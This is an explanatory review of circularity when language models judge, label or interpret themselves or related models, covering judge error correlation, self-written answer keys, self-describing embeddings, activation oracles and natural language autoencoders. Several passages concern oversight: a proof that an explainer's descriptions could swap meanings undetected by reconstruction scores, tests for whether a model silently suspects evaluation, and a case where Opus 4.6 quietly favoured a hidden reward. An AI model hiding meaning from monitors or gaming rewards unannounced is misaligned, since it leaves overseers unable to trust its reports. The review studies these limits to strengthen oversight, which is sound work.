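# Circularity when AI models are used to interpret and evaluate themselves or their close relatives

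## When a model is measured by itself or a relative

People who build and study large language models need to know whether the models' text is correct, safe and well written. Human graders used to do most of this checking, but language models now do a large share of it. The checking model is often the one that wrote the text, or another from the same developer. Researchers call this circular because the checking model may have the same gaps in knowledge and the same preferences as the model it checks.

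In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) put 8,707 exam questions to a large set of models and had other models mark the written answers right or wrong without an answer key. One marker, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, which had known answers, the order was reversed, with the smaller Qwen scoring 41% and Llama 51%. The two formats differ in difficulty, so the gap between 41% and 71% doesn't cleanly measure how much the marker inflated the smaller Qwen's score, but the change of format does not easily explain the change of order. The reversal doesn't require favouritism either, because if both Qwen models learned the same wrong answer in training, the larger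 one will mark the smaller one's mistake as correct.

### Roles and degrees of relatedness

A language model splits text into short pieces and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each piece. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them based on the surrounding text. The list at a given layer and position is called an activation. The model uses the final activations to compute a probability for every possible next piece. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that govern all these steps.

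The subject model is the model under examination. A relative is a model that shares weights, training data or a developer with the subject model. Relatives can play four roles.

An explainer is a model that describes in words what another model, or part of it, represents or does. It may read that model's activations as well as its text. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), for example, models describe "circuits", which are groups of internal components that together carry out a task.

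A judge is an ordinary language model that scores or ranks outputs in place of a human grader. Its prompt contains the text under review, some criteria and a request for a verdict. In one example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, read transcripts from Mythos 5.1's training and answered yes or no to whether Mythos 5.1 had reasoned about a grader that its instructions never mentioned.

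A critic looks for faults and describes them so that someone can fix them. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of its safety findings on Mythos 5.1 and asked what the draft misrepresented or omitted.

A labeller writes the answers that will count as correct when another model trains or sits a test.

Developers also use models to interpret and then evaluate in sequence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a procedure for the later Claude Mythos 5.2 in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript and a judge then gives a score from 1 to 10. The investigator's misreadings carry over to the judge.

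Models can be related to different degrees. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in the safeguards around them. A fine-tuned copy starts from the subject's weights and gets some further training. A student model learns from another model's outputs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, began as a Qwen model and then trained on text from DeepSeek's R1, so it has relatives at two companies. Members of one model family, such as Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.1, share a developer's line of architecture and training. Models from different developers can also behave alike because so much of their training text comes from the same web. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to these similar models too. The overlap between the judge's mistakes and the subject's is therefore what matters, and having different developers is only a rough sign of how small that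 overlap is.

### Why people do it

Models are used as evaluators mostly because there is too much for people to read. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a critical survey of the practice in search-engine research, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) count speed among its main advantages, because human assessors need training and coordination, while a model labels a document almost at once. Microsoft already uses OpenAI's GPT models to assess search results for Bing. Using models usually saves money too, but not always. In one test in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), 1,802 calls to judge models cost more than twice as much as converting the files being judged.

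Another reason to have models write tests is that, as models match or pass human ability, fewer people can write questions hard enough to distinguish between models. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) make this point in *SILENCER*.

The checker doesn't have to be a relative of the model being tested, but sometimes a relative is what the laboratory has available. *Beyond Leaderboards* recommends a judge from a different family for comparisons between vendors, but acknowledges that the judge in its own chatbot test shares a family with one of the contestants. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) notes that the overlap can arise unintentionally, when the evaluator and the system being evaluated use the same underlying model or a similar prompt.

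Another reason to prefer a relative, and especially the model itself, as the explainer is that a model might have privileged access, meaning information about itthat an observer cannot get from its inputs and outputs. If so, an outsider would explain it less well. Anthropic interviews its models about their own circumstances partly in the hope that they have such access. It reports that the concern Mythos 5.1 raised most often was whether its self-reports are valid, given that training may have produced the positive answers.

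### What a relative's approval is worth

Suppose a subject model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 200 wrong. A judge with the same 20% error rate answers each question itself and approves the subject's answer when the two match. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the judge approves whenever both models are right or both are wrong.

If the errors are independent, both models are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The judge therefore approves 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 of the answers, and an approved answer is right with probability 0.64 / 0.68, or 94%, up from 80% before the judge's approval.

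Now let the errors coincide more often than chance. Write ρ for the correlation between them, where 0 means chance overlap and 1 means that the two models fail on exactly the same questions. The probability that both are wrong becomes

0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

At ρ = 0.5, both models are wrong on 0.12 of the questions, and each is wrong alone on another 0.08. Both are right on the remaining 1 − 0.12 − 0.08 − 0.08 = 0.72. The judge approves 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84 of the answers, so an approved answer is right with probability 0.72 / 0.84, or 86%. At ρ = 1 the judge approves everything, and an approved answer is right 80% of the time, the same as without the judge.

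| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Answers differ | Approved answers that are right | Subject's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 40 | 320 | 94% | 160 of 200 |
| 0.5 | 720 | 120 | 160 | 86% | 80 of 200 |
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 0 | 80% | 0 of 200 |

More agreement is not reassuring here. As the approval rate rises from 68% to 84% to 100%, an approval provides less evidence, and at 100% it provides none.

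An evaluator also cannot infer the correlation between two models' errors from how often the models agree. Two models that are each right 91% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 84% of yes-or-no questions, and the answers they agree on are right 99% of the time. Two models that are each right 80% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5, agree just as often, but their shared answers are right only 86% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how accurate each model is. Goel and colleagues build on a measure called error consistency, which accounts for accuracy. It takes the observed agreement (0.84 for the second pair), subtracts the agreement expected if the errors were independent (0.68), and divides by the largest value that difference could have (0.32). The result is 0.5, the correlation assumed for that pair.

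A judge's approval is more reliable when questions have more options. With four options and independent errors spread evenly across the three wrong ones, two mistaken models pick the same wrong option only a third of the time, and an approved answer is right 98% of the time. Related models lose this benefit to the extent that they tend towards the same wrong option. This is why the similarity measure proposed by Goel and colleagues counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

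The calculation leaves out the effect of seeing the proposed answer, which may sway a real judge or help it spot a mistake in a solution it could not have produced. It also assumes that the judge has no self-preference, meaning that it doesn't favour its own outputs beyond what their quality justifies. Such a judge can still fall in the table's bottom row. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* found no consistent sign of judges favouring their own family.

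### A model that writes its own answer key

A model used as a labeller does more than judge answers, because its own answers define what counts as correct. Yuan and colleagues prove that, on average, this favours the model that wrote the labels.

Take T models and one question. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives the answer y. Suppose model i first writes the key and then sits the test, as two separate draws. The chance that the draws match is the sum of pᵢ(y)² over all possible answers. If model j writes the key instead, the chance is the sum of pᵢ(y) × pⱼ(y). Let E₁ be the average of the first quantity over all models, and E₂ the average of the second over all pairs. Because (pᵢ − pⱼ)² = pᵢ² + pⱼ² − 2pᵢpⱼ, subtracting one average from the other gives

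E₁ − E₂ = (1 / 2T²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Σᵧ [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]².

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so E₁ is at least as large as E₂. The pairs used to compute E₂ include each model paired with itself, and leaving those out widens the gap.

The result holds on average but can fail for a single model. Suppose model A says "yes" with probability 0.6 and model B always says "yes". A scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on its own labels and 0.6 on B's, so it does better on the other model's labels. B scores 1.0 on its own labels and 0.6 on A's. The two models therefore average 0.76 on their own labels and 0.6 on each other's, which is consistent with the result.

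The inequality does not depend on the correct answer. If that answer is "no", B gets a perfect score despite being wrong. The gap also shrinks as the models become more alike, and disappears when their probabilities are identical. So the subject may gain almost as much from a key written by a sibling as from one it wrote itself, and comparing the two scores would not reveal the problem.

In practice, models have a moderate advantage on tests they wrote themselves. Yuan and colleagues had seven models write tests, expressed each model's score as a ratio to the average of a reference group, and compared the ratios on self-written and human-written tests. The models' ratios were 0.103 higher on their own mathematics tests and 0.058 higher on their own language tests. Wrong labels were the largest of the three causes they separated. They needed human annotators to isolate the effect of question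 topics, but found this impractical and used OpenAI's o3-mini instead. Two of the seven models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are also from OpenAI, so for those two a relative replaced the human annotators. This substitution does not affect the estimate for wrong labels, which uses human-written questions with human labels.

### Consistency and accuracy

A consistency check compares answers with each other, while an accuracy check compares them with the facts. Relatives are well suited to consistency checks, which are useful because they can reveal errors without the right answer being known. When two models differ on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* ran a judge repeatedly on the same items at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from the output, and the judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of them. That is enough to distrust single verdicts. But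 a judge that never changed its verdict could still be wrong every time, and in the table above the subject is wrong in only half of the disagreements. Determining which model is wrong requires an anchor, which is a measurement whose errors do not come from the subject or its relatives. Examples are a label from a human who does not know which model wrote what, or an answer that a calculation can confirm.

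In medicine, the worst form of this problem is called incorporation bias, which arises when the test under study is part of the reference standard used to decide who is ill. The bias makes a test look more accurate than it is. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, cite a study of whether X-rays and CT scans can detect a blocked or broken shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the surgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at those same images.

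Dietz and colleagues measured a similar effect in search research. They took systems from a 2024 competition and re-sorted their results with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to rate how relevant a document is. Human assessors agreed that the re-sorting helped. But Umbrela's scores were misleading when it also evaluated the re-sorted results. It gave twelve systems scores above 0.95 out of 1, while human assessors gave the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72.

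A sibling judge usually hasn't learned from the subject's output, but it can still share the subject's errors. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) draw this distinction in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, which examines 44 studies of software that looks for infections at the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the "correct" label was a clinician's reading of the same image that the software saw. Neither reading influenced the other, yet both miss a lesion that the image does not show. Hiding the software's verdict from the clinician prevents incorporation bias but doesn't fix this problem, which requires a reference drawn from other information. One commercial product family found 92.3% of lesions when readers of the same X-rays set the standard, and 47.9% when the standard was a three-dimensional scan that specialists read blind. The two studies also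 differed in size and patients, so the standard may not account for the whole difference. Sibling language models share training data much as the clinician and the software share an image, and hiding the author's name from the judge doesn't change that.

Alkhattab and Bokhary also separate a reference's independence from its accuracy. The three-dimensional scans miss about a tenth of the disease but are still the better standard. Independence and accuracy are also separate in the approval calculation. If the judge is a sibling that errs on only 10% of questions, all of them among the subject's 200 errors, it approves 900 answers, of which 800, or 89%, are right. If the judge is instead an outsider with twice that error rate but independent errors, 94% of the answers it approves are right. However, the outsider also rejects 160 correct answers, while the sibling rejects none.

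## Asking a model to name its own embeddings and features

Researchers also ask models to describe their own internals. Researchers have no answer key for what a list of numbers inside a network means, so they usually test a description by checking whether a model can use it. That model is often the same one that wrote the description.

### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that models form concepts that differ from human ones and that familiar words hide the difference. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name can lead people to assume that the unit responds to exactly what they mean by sentiment, whereas a made-up word would not.

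Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. Their method has five steps:

1. Freeze all of the model's weights.
2. Add one new word to its vocabulary. The word's embedding starts as a copy of the embedding of an ordinary word unrelated to the concept, such as "single" or "accurate".
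3. Collect answers that show a concept, such as flattery. A stronger language model writes them, and each one follows a question that ends "Give me a [new word] answer."
4. Adjust only the new embedding, so that the frozen model becomes more likely to produce the flattering answer than its default one.
5. Ask the model what the new word means.

Each word had 2,100 training examples, built from 700 questions. None of the examples contained a definition, so any description Gemma produces must come from the embedding and the frozen model's earlier training.

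The researchers asked for descriptions in two ways. In the short version, Gemma listed synonyms. In the long version, it answered twelve questions about what such answers are like, and the researchers supplied the first few words of each reply so that Gemma would attempt a description. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, then condensed the twelve replies into one instruction, so the long "self-description" is partly the work of a related model.

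### Plug-in evaluation

Any of these descriptions could be a confabulation, meaning a fluent explanation whose content is not in the thing explained. To check, Hewitt and colleagues removed the new word from the prompt, put the description in its place and measured Gemma's behaviour on 100 new questions. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of a gap that the description closes:

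(score with the description − default score) / (score of the training examples − default score).

A description with no effect scores 0%, one with as strong an effect as the training examples scores 100%, and one with a stronger effect scores above 100%.

| Concept | How it was scored | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Word count | 36% | 39% | −1% |
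| Short answers | Word count | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | Sentence count | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | Share of words | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | Gemini judge | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | Gemini judge | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | Gemini judge | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | | 92% | 83% | 25% |

On average, the long descriptions did almost as well as the trained words, while the first synonyms did much worse. Even choosing the best synonym for each concept raised the synonyms' average to only 39%.

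Gemini-2.5-Pro, a relative of Gemma, rated answers for the three judged concepts from 1 to 10. Long descriptions averaged 101% on these concepts and 70% on the counted ones. The trained words also scored higher on the judged concepts (100% and 86%), but the first synonyms scored lower (18% and 31%). The concepts themselves probably differ in difficulty, so the higher score for long descriptions doesn't show that the judge was lenient. Human ratings of the same answers are needed to tell whether the judge contributed to the difference.

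The 127% for wrong answers shows a different weakness in plug-in evaluation. The method measures one property of the behaviour, and a description can produce that property while getting the rest wrong. The training examples came from a request for factually wrong or otherwise flawed answers, but the long description was an instruction for Gemma to reply with random words or strings of characters, leave sentences incomplete and make spelling mistakes. Gibberish also counts as wrong, so the description got a high score.

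The concept of frequently using "like" has the opposite problem. The trained word worked fully, but the long description closed only 32% of the gap. It called for a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone" and mentioned "like" as one of several informal fillers. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that even this mention came from Gemini noticing how often Gemma used "like" in its replies. If so, the useful part of the description came from Gemini's observation of Gemma's text, not from Gemma's report about itself.

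Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone" as synonyms for the same word. The word's embedding had started as a copy of "single", so the synonyms seem to reflect that starting point rather than what training added. The embedding of the word for wrong answers also started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro". Repeating the training from a different starting word would test this explanation.

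### "Give me a lack answer"

In an informal trial, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the made-up word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers. Gemma confabulated an etymology, replying that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "no", "lack" and "absence".

Hewitt and colleagues tested one of the synonyms, "lack", by adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed 65% of the gap between its usual length and the 1.2-sentence average of the training examples. Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer also fell, from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms because the words reliably cause the behaviour in models, but people would not connect them with it.

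No judge was involved here, and counting sentences leaves little room for error, but the label is still misleading. Someone told that a model is giving "lack" answers would probably expect something to be missing from them, not that they are simply short. Plug-in evaluation tests a word's effect on a model, which is enough for someone who only wants to control the model but not for someone who wants to understand it.

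Testing the word on a second model, Gemini, didn't expose the problem, because Gemini reacted the same way. Gemma and Gemini are both Google models, so the test also can't show whether unrelated models share the association. A more direct check would be to give people the label and ask them to predict the behaviour.

### Putting an activation into a prompt

In neologism learning, researchers create a new embedding and then ask the model about it. With SelfIE, a 2024 method, they ask about activations the model has already produced. Patchscopes, also from 2024, is a general framework that covers SelfIE and several older techniques. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie et al., 2026) builds on both.

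The researcher runs the model on some text and copies the activation at one layer and one position. They then write a second prompt ending in 'The meaning of [placeholder] is' and replace the placeholder's embedding with the copied activation. The model's continuation is the description.

Activations and embeddings differ in size, so the researcher usually multiplies the activation by a scale factor first. The right factor varies from one activation to the next, and a wrong one doesn't fail obviously. One direction inside a Llama model responds to event-handling code. The untrained method described it as "a small hill or mound of earth" at one scale, an alarm or detection device at another and a formal meeting at a third. All three read like dictionary definitions, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

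### Labels for neurons and features

A neuron is a single unit in a network, and its activation is one number. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 first acted as the explainer, reading passages with a neuron's activation marked on each word and writing a short label. It then acted as the simulator, using only the label to predict the neuron's activations on a passage. The score measures how closely the predicted activations match the real ones.

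OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, most scored poorly, and GPT-4's labels were worse than human-written ones. The score depends on the neurons' real activations, not only on GPT-4's opinion. But GPT-4 both wrote and read the labels, so a label using a word with a private meaning for GPT-4 could still have scored well. The scoring also favours labels that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" predicts every real activation but also many false ones, and the correlation between predicted and real activations can still be high.

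Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so later researchers mostly label the features of sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, then reconstructs the activation from that list. Its designers hope that each entry, called a feature, will stand for one concept. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a common labelling method in which a language model is given ten phrases that activate a feature and ten that don't, and names the difference. They found existing labels unreliable enough that they relabelled the 200 most important features before comparing models.

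### Adapters trained on existing labels

Pepper and colleagues used such labels to train a better version of SelfIE. They kept the language model frozen, which sets their work apart from explainers made by fine-tuning a copy of the model. Their simplest adapter changes an activation h into

f(h) = αh + b,

where α is a single number and b is a list of numbers that stays the same for every activation. For Llama-3.1-8B that makes 4,097 trained numbers. Training chooses them so that the frozen model, given f(h) in place of the placeholder, becomes more likely to write the known label for h.

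The fixed part b accounts for about 85% of the improvement in predicting labels. It carries the general style of a label and a guess at typical content. Given an activation of all zeros, which leaves only b, an adapter trained on Wikipedia topics produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". A specific and fluent description is therefore no evidence that the activation contributed anything.

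Each label received two scores. For generation scoring, the model writes short conversations that fit the label, and the score is the share of them that activate the feature. For detection scoring, the model reads the label and guesses which existing texts activate the feature. The result is an F1 score, which is 1 when the model picks every activating text and no others.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the better adapter reached 70% in generation scoring, against 50% for the original labels. But the researchers kept the best of the adapter's six attempts per feature. Paraphrasing the original labels to give them six versions as well raised their score to 60%, so the fairer estimate of the gain is about ten percentage points.

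The detection and generation scores often rank different labels highest for the same feature, even when the labelling model stays the same. For one feature, "Technical explanations of how software systems work" scored 0.80 in detection and 0 in generation, while a label about embedded or operating systems scored 0 in detection and 1 in generation. Pepper and colleagues picked this case from the strongest disagreements among 1,000 features. They attribute the pattern to breadth, because a broad label covers more of the texts that activate a feature, while a narrow one tells the model more precisely what to write.

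In these tests, the same Llama model wrote the adapter's labels and the test conversations, and judged which texts matched. Only the activations came from measurement. The model that reads a label shares associations with the model that wrote it, which is why "lack" shortened Gemma's answers. A machine-only synonym could pass generation scoring for the same reason.

Pepper and colleagues also ran tests where the right answer was known in advance, and these are better evidence. They took activations from prompts such as "Tell me about factorials" and used a separate embedding model to match each resulting description against nearly 50,000 topics. A larger adapter ranked the right topic first for 82.9% of the topics it had not been trained on, compared with 0.04% for untrained SelfIE.

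Another test used prompts like "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", where the model has to identify Plato to reach the answer but writes only "Athens". The adapter's descriptions named the unwritten intermediate answer for 91% of 500 such prompts, compared with 56% without training. A prompt counted as a success if any one of its about 6,400 descriptions matched, so this result shows that the information can be found, but is weaker evidence that any single description can be trusted.

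### Networks that learned nothing

If a label score reflects what a network has learned, a network that has learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and with the models before training. As a further control, they gave every word in the trained models' input a new random embedding each time it appeared.

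They trained sparse autoencoders on each version and had Llama-3.1-70B label 100 features per autoencoder. The same Llama model then read passages with certain words marked and judged, from the label alone, whether the marks showed where the feature was active. The score is the probability that Llama ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

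In the larger models, the trained and random networks got similar scores, while the control with changing embeddings stayed near 0.5. In a random network, the word "small" still enters as the same list of numbers every time, and the difference between these results suggests that random layers preserve enough of that pattern for an autoencoder to find it. One feature from a random network activated on "small", and Llama labelled it as adjectives describing size. The label is roughly right, but it describes the input text rather than anything the network learned.

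Other labels from random networks did not even describe the text well. For example, a feature that activated on the fragment "lat" got a label covering common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives in various contexts.

A high score therefore shows that a label helps predict where a feature activates, not that training created the feature or that the network uses it. Using an unrelated explainer doesn't solve this problem, which arose even though the explainer was Meta's Llama and the features came from EleutherAI's Pythia. The comparison with a random network exposed the problem.

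The result comes from only one explainer, and random versions of the smallest models did score lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained networks. In the later layers of trained models, features responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features of random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. The average label score didn't reflect this difference.

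In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Their partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The mildest of these baselines is not purely random, though, because each feature's direction can move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point falls to 0.8. The learned component can therefore be up to 0.6 times as long as the whole direction, which is a lot in a space with thousands of dimensions.

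Their other experiment doesn't have this weakness, because they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and could check how many the autoencoders recovered. This revealed a failure that wasn't visible in the reconstruction scores. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth found 43%.

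### An embedding that scores its own classification

To measure how much a system gains from scoring itself, a researcher has to keep its output fixed and change only the scorer. Awad (2026) did this in *General Classification for Digital Knowledge* with text embedding models, which are simpler than language models because they don't generate text. An embedding model turns a whole text into a list of numbers, and similar texts get similar lists.

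Awad used one such model, MiniLM, to sort 10,000 scientific papers into a tree of 110 classes. The same embeddings determine which papers count as similar when the algorithm builds the classes, assign each new text to the nearest class, and supply the graph of similar texts used for scoring. The score, called skill, is higher when similar texts share a small class. It is 0 if the classification separates nothing and 1 if it matches a standard clustering of the same graph.

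Awad then filed 500 library books into the classes and scored the result on graphs from MiniLM and two other embedding models. Awad also built the classification with each of the three models in turn. Skill averaged 0.806 on the graph from the model that had built the classes and 0.731 on the graphs from the other two, a difference of 0.075. On scientific papers held out from the fitting, the difference was only 0.022 (0.926 against 0.904).

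The advantage of being scored with its own embedding did not decide the MiniLM classification's ranking. Its classification of the 500 books beat every existing scheme, including the call numbers assigned by librarians, on all nine graphs that Awad tried. But the test changed only the scoring. The embedding that had built the classes still assigned every book to its class, so the full effect of the circularity could be larger.

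The classes are another reason for caution. The scheme had previously been given only scientific papers, and most of the library books first landed in a class called "Image generation and editing" because it was the closest match for short book titles. The algorithm later split off a group that it labelled "Harry / potter / adventures". The resulting classification still had a skill of 0.80 on MiniLM's own graph, compared with 0.42 for the librarians' call numbers, but Awad declined to count that as a win.

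## Explainers built from copies of the model they explain

Pepper and colleagues trained a small adapter, but other researchers fine-tune a whole copy of the subject model to read activations. A fine-tuned copy can learn much more than an adapter, including unwanted behaviors that its training happens to reward.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the subject that answers questions about the subject's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", in which each question mark at the start holds a place for one activation. After the copy's second layer, they add the subject's activation v to the copy's own activation h at that place:

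h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The scaling gives the added activation the same length as the one already there. The copy then processes the prompt as usual and writes an answer.

Training uses about a million examples, with answers taken from the text the subject was reading, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came just before. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on a secret word that did not appear in the text. Another team had trained a model to hint at the word but never say it. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals.

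One weakness of oracles is that their answers can be guesses based on the question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, it confabulated a reason involving memorable brand names. The main method they propose does not use a question.

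### Two copies and a reconstruction score

A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, and both start as copies of the subject. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an estimate of the original activation. Its copy of the subject is cut off at the layer the activation came from, with a small trained output step on top.

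Write h for the activation, z for the description and AR(z) for the reconstructor's output. With every activation scaled to length 1, the loss is

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖².

The researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would produce.

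Training has two stages:

1. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at a random point and lists what a language model must be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the subject's activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. FVE reaches about 0.3 to 0.4.
2. In reinforcement learning, the verbaliser writes new descriptions and the reconstructor turns them back into activations. Descriptions that lead to a smaller error become more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the warm-start style. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. For Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8.

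The loss never compares the description with the facts. It rewards a statement, true or false, only if the statement helps the reconstructor. The loss also doesn't require readable text. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers degenerated into garbled text while FVE kept rising.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can detect this kind of failure. Suppose the verbaliser swaps "praise" and "blame" wherever they occur, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. In symbols, if σ is the swap and AV is the verbaliser, then

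(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV.

Every activation is reconstructed exactly as before, so the score is unchanged, but a person reading the description would believe the opposite of the truth. Any reversible rewording also leaves the score unchanged. The proof shows only that a good score can't rule out such swaps, not that training leads to them.

The warm start and the penalty for straying from it keep the text readable, so the summaries by Opus 4.5 have a large influence. Denamganaï describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who warm-started an autoencoder for a Qwen model on implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal version, but a judge model found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. They tried to limit these by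 using mostly ordinary text instead of chats, but did not study the effect carefully.

### Other Claude models in the process

When the subject is a Claude model, other related models are involved besides the two copies and the summary writer. The table lists where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used language models and how they checked each one.

| Task | Model | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Describing and reconstructing activations | Two copies of the subject | Rewording the descriptions; steering the subject with edited ones |
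| Writing the warm-start summaries | Opus 4.5 | No careful study |
| Sorting claims in descriptions into true and false | Haiku 4.5 | Judged generally reliable, with some errors |
| Flagging descriptions that mention a test | A prompted grader | 186 descriptions graded by hand, 97% agreement |
| Making test prompts more realistic | Claude | Manual spot checks that the task stayed the same |
| Auditing a model with a planted objective | Sonnet 4.6 | The researchers know the objective |
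| Grading the audit reports | Opus 4.6 | 22 reports graded by hand |

The hand grading checks the graders but not the accuracy of the descriptions. The 97% agreement means that the grader reads a description much as two of the researchers do, but a description can clearly mention a test when nothing in the subject corresponds to it. The check on the audit grader is even weaker, because the researchers adjusted its instructions until it matched their verdicts on those 22 reports. Its agreement on them is therefore weak evidence of its error rate on other reports.

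Evidence about the model being explained has to come from outside the explainer, and the clearest example is a search of training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the explainer's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the Russian reply began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language. These examples are good evidence because their content doesn't depend on how any Claude model reads an activation. But one success doesn't show how often such leads are right.

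The researchers also tested descriptions by steering, which means adding a list of numbers to the subject's activations and watching its behaviour. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The description of Opus's activation at the end of the line, before it had written anything, already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Opus's activation. Opus then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

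Adding a "mouse" direction might make the word "mouse" more likely whether or not Opus had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered Opus with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers much more often. The researchers chose this edit for its ordinary meaning, and Opus's behaviour changed as that meaning predicts, which is evidence that these words were not a private code. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and does not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

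### Descriptions that mention a test

Auditors want to know whether a model suspects a test without saying so, because a model that suspects a test may behave better. Since nobody can observe the suspicion directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should raise or lower it and checked whether the explainer's descriptions changed accordingly. They sampled descriptions at 50 random points in each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of them mentioned a test.

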